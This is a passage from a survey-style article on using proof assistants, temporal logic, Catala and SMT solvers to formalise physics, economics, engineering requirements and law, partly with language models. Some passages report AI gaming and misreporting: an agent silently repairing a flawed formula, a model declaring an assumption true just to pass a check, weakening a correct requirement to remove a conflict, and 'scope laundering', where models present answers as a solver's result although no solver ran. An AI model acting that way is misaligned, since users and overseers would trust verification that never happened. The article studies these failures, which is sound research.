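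Many of these problems include the relevant physics among their assumptions. In one, an object's position is 3t² − 2t metres after t seconds, and the task is to show that its acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and its initial velocity is −2 metres per second. The hypotheses include the formula for motion under constant acceleration, so the proof mostly compares coefficients. That is reasonable for an exercise on using the formula, but the proof doesn't check the formula itself.

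In chemistry, Tyler Josephson's group has formalised derivations in chemical physics and thermodynamics, as well as dimensional analysis, the practice of checking that the units in an equation agree. Dimensional analysis would show that the formula for a pendulum's period is wrong if it were written upside down, as 2π√(g/L), because the result would not be a time, but it would not reveal a missing 2π, which has no units. LeanBET, a more recent project by the group, verifies surface area calculations. Krippendorf and colleagues cite it as early work towards the larger goal of verifying the theory that connects an experimental procedure to the quantity it measures.

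### Theoretical economics

Theoretical economics is easier to formalise than physics in one respect, because its papers usually state definitions and theorems explicitly. Physicists tend to mix assumptions, calculations and interpretation, and Krippendorf and colleagues think working out what to formalise is often the hardest part.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research on markets, auctions, voting and recommendation systems. By July 2026, agents had fully formalised 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and partly formalised another four. Garg wrote none of the library's 986,391 lines himself. Each paper used about a week's allowance of a $200-a-month subscription. At the usual price per token, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost around $16,000.

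Shared definitions make a paper's own formalisation much shorter. Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching took 388 lines of its own, because the agents had moved most of the groundwork into the shared library. A paper on how ride-hailing companies should pay drivers during surges took 142,948 lines. Lean's libraries have less support for the continuous probability that such papers use.

To check the translations, one language model turns each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg acknowledges that these models may make the same mistakes as the translator. People had reviewed only 10 of the 27 statements in one paper and none in the others. Anyone who reviews a paper's statements also has to trust the library's definitions of terms such as "convex". Garg himself found it hard to judge the Lean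 definition of Thompson sampling, a common method for choosing between uncertain options. A group led by Xiaohui Bei has independently built another library called EconCSLib, in which Lean experts write and check the main definitions, but this approach takes more expert time.

Checking a derivation does not test whether its modelling assumptions are realistic. For example, Gale and Shapley's theorem assumes that applicants can rank all their options, and whether real applicants can do so is an empirical question.

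### Errors in published papers

The clearest case of an error found by formalising a physics paper comes from Tooby-Smith and concerns the Higgs field. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components, and a popular extension has two doublets. A function called the potential gives the energy of the two doublets for each of their possible values. The theory is stable only if the potential has a lower bound. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a condition for this bound to exist.

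The potential V depends on an overall size K, which is positive, and a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, which can be thought of as a direction:

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

The theory's parameters determine the functions J₂ and J₄. The 2006 condition requires that, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This ensures that V has a lower bound in each direction, but not that a single bound holds for all directions, which stability requires.

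In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². The condition holds because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0. In the direction k = (cos s, −sin s, 0), where s is a small angle, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄), or roughly −1/s². That is about −100 when s = 0.1 and about −10,000 when s = 0.01, so V has no lower bound overall.

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential satisfies the condition but is unstable. He also proved a correct replacement, which requires that J₄ is never negative and that some constant c, the same for all directions, makes J₂² at most 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

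He expects the error to have little effect on later work. It arises only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the part of the potential that contains J₄, for which the 2006 paper's conclusions stand. Even so, to his knowledge it is the first non-trivial error found by formalising a physics paper. He did not use AI extensively. He had chosen the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalise and unlikely to contain a mistake, and he worries that many other physics papers would fail the same scrutiny. A single case cannot give an error rate, but this one is stronger evidence of errors in other papers than it would be if the paper had been chosen because it looked suspicious.

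Garg, by contrast, has found no fatal mistakes in the economics papers, but several small errors, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. One printed bound seems to be missing a factor of 2, and a strict inequality in another paper holds only if certain probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. Where a published proof failed, the agents found a new one. The compiled code alone would not reveal such changes, as with the cubic polynomial that GPT-6 Astra silently repaired. Garg's agents therefore have to write a report on each paper that lists added assumptions and departures from the published proof. He is unsure what to do with the findings, because issuing a correction for every such gap could overwhelm the field with errata.

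### The case for formal physics, and its limits

Krippendorf and colleagues' main argument, published in October 2026, is that an AI system can produce a derivation in minutes that an expert needs days to check. If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. They also want to prove results about whole classes of theories, for instance that no theory of a certain kind can explain dark matter. A proof would establish this, whereas generating thousands of candidate theories and finding none that works would not.

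Sarra works for Axiomatic AI, a company that develops formalisation tools, and Tooby-Smith maintains Physlib, so both have an interest in the matter. But they acknowledge that AI is weaker at choosing definitions and organising libraries than at writing proofs. Asking a model to formalise as much as possible and looking at the result afterwards usually produces a huge body of code whose definitions no person has checked. Volunteers then have to review it, and they get little credit. Physlib therefore keeps a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, for contributions that have had a lighter review.

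They expect the most benefit in fields with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory and quantum information. Fields that depend on fitting curves to data are less suitable, although researchers there could still state their error bounds formally. They think formalisation could do more harm than good in history, because it would make arguments that logic cannot settle look certain.

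### Papers that argue from data

Most scientific papers have no long derivation to check. A clinical trial, for example, might measure patients' blood pressure after treatment and use a t-test to decide whether the average differs from a reference value. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true average equalled the reference value. The calculation assumes that the measurements come from a normally distributed population, one whose values follow a bell curve.

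*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) presents a tool that checks whether a program uses such statistical tests properly. The analyst annotates the program with what each test requires and what conclusion it supports. StatWhy then uses SMT solvers to check that the conclusion follows and that no requirement is missing. It cannot prove that the population is normally distributed, because researchers see only a sample. As with the pendulum's equation of motion, the analyst has to state the assumption for the formal check and judge separately whether it is true.

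StatWhy also records the tests a program has run, which helps reveal the common abuse of reporting only significant results. If a drug has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Reporting that result alone would be misleading. The record shows the other 19 tests if they are in the program, but not if the researchers ran them elsewhere.

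A language model could probably write StatWhy's annotations today, but this might defeat their purpose. Kawamoto and colleagues want analysts to consider whether each requirement holds. A model could declare the population normal just to make the program pass, and the check would succeed without anyone having considered whether that was true.

Other parts of a data-based paper can also be checked formally. Statistical methods depend on theorems, and Blanchet cites Stat-Lean, a Lean library for statistics, and CausalSmith, a system for research on causal inference. Researchers have used Isabelle to verify that Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by random sampling, converge under stated assumptions. A proof assistant could also confirm that an analysis program implements the method the paper describes and that the reported figures follow from the recorded data. It could not detect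 a badly calibrated instrument, an unrepresentative group of patients or invented measurements, because the formalisation takes the data as given.

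## Turning engineering requirements into temporal logic

An engineering requirement specifies how a system must behave over time, such as that an alarm must follow a fault. First-order logic has no built-in notion of time, so translations into it tend to lose the timing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes translating the requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas for an SMT solver. The requirement that "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" became a condition on the machine's current state.

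Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "the pump is on" is either true or false. Four operators relate the steps to one another:

- **G p** (always): p is true now and at every later step.
- **F p** (eventually): p is true now or at some later step.
- **X p** (next): p is true at the next step.
- **p U q** (until): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

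The rule that a red traffic light must stay red until it turns yellow becomes G(red → (red U yellow)).

Signal temporal logic extends LTL with deadlines and measured quantities. F[0,30] p means that p becomes true within 30 time units, and a basic statement can be a comparison such as "flow ≥ 50". A translator must therefore also get physical units and numerical thresholds right. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most research on translation into temporal logic has not had to do this.

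### How long the output may take

Consider the requirement "When the mode is valid, the output shall be computed." Here are two candidate translations:

- **Immediate:** G(valid → output)
- **Eventual:** G(valid → F output)

The timeline shows a system that needs two steps to do the calculation. After step 5, nothing changes.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode valid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
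| Output computed | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

This run violates the immediate formula at steps 1 and 2, when the mode is valid but there is no output yet. It satisfies the eventual formula, because an output follows every valid step.

If the engineers accept a short delay, the eventual formula is too permissive, because it would also accept a run in which the first output came at step 3,000,000. No test could expose a violation, because however long the testers waited, the output might still arrive at the next step. The formula needs a deadline, such as the two-step limit in G(valid → F[0,2] output). The run in the table meets this deadline but would miss a deadline of one step.

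Engineers also have to decide when the clock starts. In G(valid → F[0,2] output), a new clock starts at every valid step, so the system has to keep producing outputs while the mode lasts. If engineers want to require only one output each time the mode becomes valid, they need a formula that starts the clock only at the change from invalid to valid.

The English sentence doesn't contain the deadline, so someone has to supply it. Systems such as *ClarifySTL* (2026) ask for clarification before they translate. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this by hand for a robot that helps people dress. Two researchers rewrote 146 safety requirements in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that converts such sentences into temporal logic. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. The expert drew on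 laboratory experience to set "timely" at 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. Removing duplicates left 117 requirements. Four of these had no timing, which FRET interprets as "eventually", so they permit unlimited delay.

### Requirements from two spacecraft systems

The requirement about the valid mode is a simplified version of one from a spacecraft. For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two systems, one that turns a spacecraft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that controls thrusters and fuel. Two annotators independently translated each requirement into LTL, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas.

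When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for a translation, it got 49 of the 112 right (43.8%). It found 98.5% of the basic statements but often combined them wrongly. The researchers therefore had the language model break each sentence into a tree instead of writing the formula. In one example, a warning light must eventually come on if the temperature goes above 50 while the system is in valid mode. The model first identifies the mode in which the requirement applies, then splits the rest into smaller parts until only basic statements remain. A conventional program checks the tree and converts it into LTL by fixed rules.

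With this method, GPT-4o's score rose to 88.4% and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 34.8% to 86.6%. Building the tree in stages was essential, because when GPT-4o had to produce the whole tree at once, it scored 58.9%, less than the 65.2% it scored with no tree. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports a similar benefit from having models write FRET's restricted English before the formula.

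GPT-4o's typical mistakes involved time and nesting. In the requirement about the valid mode, it left out F and so demanded an immediate output. Another requirement concerns a navigation system with two modules. The system must use a weighted average of their angles "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". Abbreviating the two exceptions to "exit", the formulas were in essence:

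- **GPT-4o:** G((dual ∧ ¬exit) → average)
- **Reference:** G(dual → (average U exit))

GPT-4o translated "unless" as a plain "and not". If the dual-mode signal dropped out briefly without either exception occurring, the reference formula would still require the average, but GPT-4o's would not.

The reference formula also has a problem, because under the standard definition p U q requires q to happen at some point. A spacecraft whose two modules worked forever without GPS would therefore violate the formula. The usual translation of "unless" allows for this case by adding a second possibility, (average U exit) ∨ G average. Scores against reference formulas depend on choices like this one, and outsiders cannot check the other choices because most of the data are confidential. Ma and colleagues also excluded requirements with explicit deadlines, which LTL is not designed to express.

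The method's remaining 13 errors came from ambiguous wording. Under one requirement, the control system had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model translated this phrase as F (eventually), but the experts wanted X (at the next step). They used a diagram of the tree to correct all 13 formulas within ten minutes.

### Correcting a translation with people or symbolic tools

An earlier system, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), also lets people edit parts of a translation. Its language model lists each piece of the formula with the phrase of the sentence it came from. The user can change, add or delete any of these pairs, and the model then rewrites the formula.

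Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a model. OpenAI's Codex translated 16 correctly at the first attempt (44.4%), and 31 after up to three rounds of editing (86.1%). At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold now or at the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), but Codex's formula required b exactly two steps later, G(a → X X b). Changing one pair fixed this. The researchers did the editing themselves and knew what each expert had meant, so the test shows that errors are easy to repair once noticed, but doesn't show whether an engineer would notice them.

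*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic tools to do some of the correcting. It works with small models that a company can run on its own computers, so confidential requirements can stay in-house. The system retrieves similar sentences with known translations and adds them to the prompt. As the model writes, a filter blocks any word or symbol that would break LTL's grammar. A parser then returns any remaining errors to the model, and a solver checks whether the finished formulas contradict one another.

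The researchers tested four models on 70 requirements, with different parts of the system switched on. Enforcing the grammar, and including it in the prompt, made more formulas well formed for every model but fewer of them correct. Qwen2.5-14B's share of well-formed formulas rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, while its share of correct ones fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. The retrieved examples more than made up for this. In the best configuration, Qwen got 78.6% right, and the much smaller Phi-3-mini rose from 24.2% to 64.2%.

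On nl2spec's 36 hard sentences, Qwen scored 75.0%, but some of the stored examples had the same structure as the test sentences. Without those examples it scored 50.0%, or 63.9% if other plausible readings also counted as correct. A company could use this dependence on stored examples by storing its own preferred readings, because changing the stored translation of one ambiguous sentence changed how the model translated similar ones.

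### Explanations and timelines for engineers

Most engineers don't write requirements to be translated into logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models from 2025 15 requirements drawn from seven software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, using a prompt with only two worked examples, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

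The models' average accuracy ranged from 63% (GPT 5-mini) to 83% (GPT 5.2). At least one of a model's five attempts was correct for 87–93% of the requirements, but this helps only if someone on the team can recognise the correct formula. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

A requirement's length and apparent difficulty were poor predictors of translation errors. One requirement rated hard, to retry a failed setup until one of several things happens, was translated correctly all 30 times, probably because its wording closely matches the logical operators for "if" and "until". Only 17% of translations were correct for a requirement that permits manual override in a certain mode unless either of two conditions holds. A typical wrong translation was G((mode ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)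 → X override), where c₁ and c₂ are the two conditions. This permits the override when neither condition holds, but doesn't forbid it when either does. Formula C in the museum example has the same mistake, since it doesn't require anyone to pay.

For engineers who don't read logic, each model also wrote a paragraph or two explaining how the formula matched the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations useful, particularly for the harder formulas. They also recommend ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline, but they did not test either aid on engineers. An explanation of the override formula could easily sound right, since everything in the formula is true of the requirement. But if engineers saw that the formula accepted a run in which the override was available under a forbidden condition, they would know that something was wrong.

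*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates such runs automatically. Two language models, each at two settings, translate the same text, giving four formulas in total. Software finds short runs that some of the formulas accept and others reject. A language model then judges which of these runs the text allows, and the translators revise their formulas. On robot instructions without ambiguous timing, this method was 96.4% accurate, while the same translators were 93.4% accurate without the comparison.

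Real rules are much harder to translate. The robot instructions average 9 words, while sections of Virginia's driving law average 273. The four initial formulas agreed in meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the driving laws. The laws had no reference translations, so for each of 106 final formulas, the researchers took one run that violated the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. The run broke the law in 89 cases (84%). The 17 formulas that failed this check are therefore wrong, and any of the other 89 could still be wrong because each was checked on only one run.

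### Checks before the system exists

Some errors are detectable from the formal requirements alone, before anyone has built the system or a model of it. A solver can check consistency, for example, which means that at least one possible run satisfies all the requirements. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSat*, give three requirements for an irrigation controller, with time in whole units:

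1. At every time from 0 to 100, the flow must reach at least 50 litres a minute at some point 10 to 40 units later.
2. Whenever the flow reaches 50 between times 0 and 120, it must fall below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30.
3. The flow must stay below 100 from time 0 to 120.

In under a second, their solver finds that no pattern of flow meets all three requirements and identifies the first two as conflicting. Each low period lasts for at least 31 consecutive time points. Under the first requirement, applied 10 units before a low period starts, flow must be high at some point in the first 31 points of that period. Changing 40 to 41 would remove the contradiction. But solvers can be wrong. An earlier one, which two of the same researchers helped develop, sometimes accepted contradictory requirements.

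A mistranslation can also cause a contradiction. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver correctly reported a conflict. When they reworded the second as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as "no request is ever made". The solver again reported a conflict, but this time because the mistranslation contradicted the third requirement.

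Requirements can be consistent and still impossible to implement, because a system doesn't control its environment. A set of requirements is realisable if some system can meet them all whatever its environment does. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, added a realisability check to FRET. Their example is a machine that mixes liquids. Valve 0 must open immediately when someone presses the start button and the tank is not yet full to the first mark, and it must close immediately when someone presses the emergency button. These requirements are consistent, since both can be met if nobody presses both buttons at once. But no controller can prevent a person from pressing both while the tank is below the first mark, and the valve would then have to be open and closed at the same time. The engineers need to give the emergency button priority.

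Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar conflict in the requirements for the dressing robot. One required it to confirm a command immediately in ambiguous or risky situations, while others required it to use more than one form of communication before confirming. They also found that the requirements underspecified the robot's starting state. The check timed out on some groups of requirements and ignored the probabilities in others.

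A requirement can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because its trigger never occurs. Suppose an engineer writes "In manual and automatic mode, the display shall show the speed", meaning in either mode. A translator that takes "and" literally would produce G((manual ∧ automatic) → speed shown). If another requirement prevents the two modes from being active together, this formula never requires the display to show the speed, yet the set is still consistent and realisable. A solver can catch the error by searching for a run that meets every requirement and in which the trigger occurs at least once, and finding none. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks have become standard in commercial tools that test a design against its specification. A vacuous requirement may be deliberate, though, such as an alarm for a situation that should never arise.

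The formula G(valid → F output) passes all three checks even if the spacecraft needs its output within two steps. It creates no contradiction, a system can meet it by computing the output at once, and the mode does become valid. Making a requirement less demanding of the system can never create a contradiction or make the set unrealisable, so the first two checks cannot detect a translation that is too weak. They can even lead to weak translations. LTLGuard reports conflicts to its language model, and the easiest way to resolve a conflict may be to weaken a correct requirement.

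## Turning statutes and contracts into formal rules

Engineers can rewrite an ambiguous requirement, but someone who formalises a statute has to work with the text the legislature passed, and the courts have the final word on what it means. In other respects, statutes suit formalisation better than most prose because they define many of their terms and list the conditions for each result. Researchers were turning them into programs long before language models existed.

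### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 logical rules that a version of Prolog could run. She had no expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the project in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*.

Under the Act's first provision, someone born in the UK after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or settled in the country. In Prolog, this is roughly:

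```prolog
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), birth_date(X, D), act_in_force(D),
    parent(Z, X), qualifies(Z, D).
qualifies(Z, D) :- citizen_on(Z, D).
qualifies(Z, D) :- settled_on(Z, D).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the last two lines give alternative ways for a parent to qualify. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, Prolog works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions. The system prompts the user for any facts it needs, such as Peter's date of birth, and can then list the rules it applied.

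Sadri had to revise the early rules repeatedly as she reached later sections. Under one section, illegitimate children become legitimate when their parents marry, so whether a man counts as a child's father can depend on the date. She therefore had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

The rule for abandoned babies caused a different problem. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". But Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so it would conclude that unknown parents do not qualify and refuse citizenship to the children the provision protects. The researchers rewrote the rule so that the program considers the contrary only when both parents are known. They also noticed that if the parents are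 found later and neither of them qualified, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears, but the Act does not provide for this.

The program left out case law, of which there was none when the project began. It also left vague terms such as "good character" undefined. It could assume that such a condition held and include the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, objects in its review *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that users may interpret these terms differently from the courts, whose interpretation prevails. Sergot and colleagues tested the program on only a few real and imaginary people. They accept that the rules themselves, unlike the conclusions that follow from them, cannot be rigorously justified.

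### How Catala represents exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes much later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows this order. Each paragraph of the law appears in the file with its code directly below it, so a lawyer and a programmer can work through the text together.

Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, on the profit from selling a home. Its first paragraphs say in essence:

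- **(a)** The profit is untaxed if the seller owned the property, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale.
- **(b)(1)** At most $250,000 is untaxed.
- **(b)(2)(A)** For a couple filing jointly, the limit is $500,000 if at least one spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has recently used the exemption for another sale.

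The translation starts by declaring the information that the law presupposes, such as the periods during which each person owned the property and lived in it. It then states the general rule in (a). The programmer has to decide what "two years" means, and writes 730 days because a regulation treats a year as 365 days. The programmer also has to decide whether the periods of ownership and residence must coincide, and records them separately because they need not.

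The limit and its exception come last. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

To find the limit, Catala checks the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the general value, and if exactly one applies, it uses that one. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. A single person who makes a $400,000 profit on a home therefore pays tax on $150,000 of it, while a couple who meet the conditions in (b)(2)(A) pay no tax on the same profit. Without the word "exception", the program would find two limits with equal priority for the couple and stop.

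Merigoux and colleagues also proved, in the proof assistant F*, that the core steps of turning Catala into ordinary code preserve a program's meaning. The proof doesn't protect against a wrong reading of the law, so they rely on the lawyer for that, and they tested how well newcomers could do the job. They gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction and some code for Section 121 with a ≤ sign reversed. Seven students said that they could certify the code as matching the law, but five of them had missed the error. The researchers still found the results encouraging after a two-hour session.

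They then formalised the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their test results matched those of the official online simulator. But when they read the simulator's source code, part of the OpenFisca project, they found that it omitted a legal exemption from the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. The error has since been fixed. *Closing the Loop* places the error in the software that the benefits agency uses to calculate payments, but Merigoux and colleagues report it only in the simulator's code, so their finding isn't evidence that families received the wrong amounts.

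According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law. The work is slow, however. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to formalise about 15% of Section 121.

### Catala code written by language models

Language models could speed this up, and the most quoted figure for their performance is 88.8%, the share of GPT-4.1's translations that were syntactically valid in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. For that paper, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 French legal provisions that people had already translated into Catala, and had GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, translate 89 of them. With no examples in the prompt, only 2.2% of its translations were valid. One example raised this to 46.1%, and 16 examples raised it to 88.8%, or 79 of the 89. The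 best of the smaller models they fine-tuned reached 93.3%.

Valid syntax means only that a parser accepts the code. The researchers measured how closely each translation resembled the human one. They did not run the code to see whether it gave the right benefit or tax, because the few available tests apply to whole programs rather than single provisions. Resemblance is a poor guide to correctness. One translation lost marks for writing "up to and including 30 April" where the reference had the equivalent "before 1 May". Another closely resembled its reference but applied a housing-benefit figure until the end of December 2023, although the reference stops at the start of October. In some cases the model made up dates that were not in the provision. One translation dropped an exception that began "except in the case of".

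The task was also easier than formalising a statute from scratch, because the researchers supplied the data types and legal terms for each provision. They think the output could serve as a draft for a programmer and a lawyer to correct, but do not claim that anyone could use it unedited to calculate a country's taxes. Newer models would no doubt produce valid Catala more often.

*DeonticBench* (2026) applied a stricter criterion to Prolog programs that models wrote for legal questions, keeping a program only if it ran without errors or warnings and gave the known answer. A wrong rule can still give the right answer to one question, so testing a program on many completed tax forms gives stronger evidence that its rules are correct. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, points out that if the known answers come from someone who read the same law, a program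 can score well by repeating that person's misreading.

### Adding duties and deadlines

Catala was designed for calculations, but contracts and regulations consist largely of duties. In ordinary logic, the obvious translation of "the recipient must not disclose the information" is "the recipient does not disclose the information". If the recipient discloses it anyway, the facts contradict the contract, and the formal version no longer gives meaningful answers. A formal contract has to remain usable after a breach, because that is when people most need to consult it.

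In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald propose an extension of Catala that treats obligations, permissions and prohibitions as separate types and lets one obligation trigger another. It also includes rules for calculating dates. In German law, for example, a one-month period that starts with an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday.

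Heydari and Leowald propose having a language model write the rules and an SMT solver check that they satisfy certain properties for every input, for example that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. Rules that made every deadline a week too long would still pass this check, so they also propose tests based on worked examples from legal commentaries. They have not yet compared their design with existing systems. Their evidence that models can write the rules is the 88.8% figure, which, as they correctly say, measures syntax.

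### Non-disclosure agreements under strict logic

A contract can be hard to formalise even when it involves no calculation, because its conclusions often depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often this happens. They started from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs an extract from an agreement with a statement, and a label gives the relation between them. The original labels reflect how people normally read contracts. Wang and colleagues replaced them with labels based on strict logic:

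- **Entailed:** the extract cannot be true while the statement is false.
- **Contradicted:** the extract and the statement cannot both be true.
- **Neutral:** neither of these holds.

They report relabelling 400 examples, although their label counts add up to 500. In the largest change, 71 statements moved from "entailed" to "neutral", about a third of those originally labelled as entailed, going by the counts. Another 18 moved from "contradicted" to "neutral", and 20 labels changed in other ways.

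In one extract, for example, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The corresponding statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept this, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the extract doesn't establish.

People found the strict standard hard to apply. Two annotators gave the same label in 81% of cases, with a kappa of 0.627 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician made the final decision. Some of the final labels are debatable. One extract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The statement that this may include spoken information was labelled neutral because the extract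 does not mention speech. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the extract does cover speech, since speaking is a way of disclosing information.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models on 610 examples, including modified statements that no longer needed the missing assumption. Each model first answered directly. It also translated the extract and the statement into first-order logic, and the researchers ran the SMT solver Z3 on the result. Finally, the researchers told the model to run the solver and give its own answer based on the formulas. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

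| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from the formulas | Solver's answer | Unusable solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model scored higher than the solver did with that model's formulas. The solver's errors must come mainly from the translations, because the labels follow strict logic and a solver with faithful formulas would agree with every correct label. Unusable code also counts as a wrong answer, and without it the solver's score with DeepSeek's formulas would be about 59%. The instructions may have added to these errors, because they required the models to write out assumptions from the legal context, while the labels allow none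 beyond the extract. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement.

Wang and colleagues identify three kinds of failure. The most worrying is what they call scope laundering, in which a model presents an answer as the solver's result although no solver produced it. The model outputs "entailed" or "contradicted", but running Z3 on the same formulas gives "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when unusable code was excluded. Some of these answers were correct, which helps explain how models outscored the solver, but users would be wrong to think that a solver had checked them. The simplest protection is for other software to run the solver and show its output directly, so that users don't have to rely on the model's description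 of it.

In implicit constraint blindness, the solver correctly finds an entailment or contradiction that the model misses in its own formulas. This was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude. The remaining kind of error, program synthesis failure, is faulty solver code. Llama, for example, often mixed Python with the solver's own input language. The models had three chances to repair their code, and only Claude always succeeded.

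Better models should make fewer coding errors, but they cannot make the 71 relabelled statements follow from the extracts alone. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change "neutral" to "entailed", then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the clause about permitted use, the question would be whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. They have not tested this, but it would give the lawyer one specific question to answer instead of a page of formulas to review.

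### The dispute over "reasonable"

Some terms are vague on purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but a judge has to decide whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Lawyers call such words open-textured, and "reasonable" is among the most common.

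One side in the dispute holds that formalising a rule fixes a meaning that the law left open. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that Catala forces a programmer to commit to one interpretation. Bae cites an experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. The other side replies that a formal rule can leave an open term as an input for a person to decide, as Sadri's program did with "good character". The Catala version of Section 121 also takes as input the periods when a property was someone's principal residence, so a person with two homes has to decide beforehand which one was the principal residence.

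Both positions can be tested on a clause from an imaginary lease: "The landlord may enter the flat if she has given reasonable notice, and not otherwise." Here are two translations:

- **Fixed:** MayEnter ↔ (HoursOfNotice ≥ 24)
- **Input:** MayEnter ↔ (NoticeGiven ∧ Reasonable)

In the second, a person decides whether Reasonable is true.

| Situation | Fixed | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A week's notice of a routine inspection | may enter | a person decides |
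| An hour's notice, with water leaking into the flat below | may not enter | a person decides |
| A day's notice to a tenant who the landlord knows is in hospital | may enter | a person decides |
| No notice | may not enter | may not enter |

The fixed version is predictable, but a court could easily disagree with its results for the leak and the hospital. The parties could have written "24 hours" and chose not to, so the objection succeeds against this translation. It doesn't succeed against the second one, which keeps the parties' word and leaves the judgement to a person. However, the second formula settles only the case in which there was no notice. That is very little for this clause, but the approach would be more useful in a long contract with one vague term among many deadlines and exceptions.

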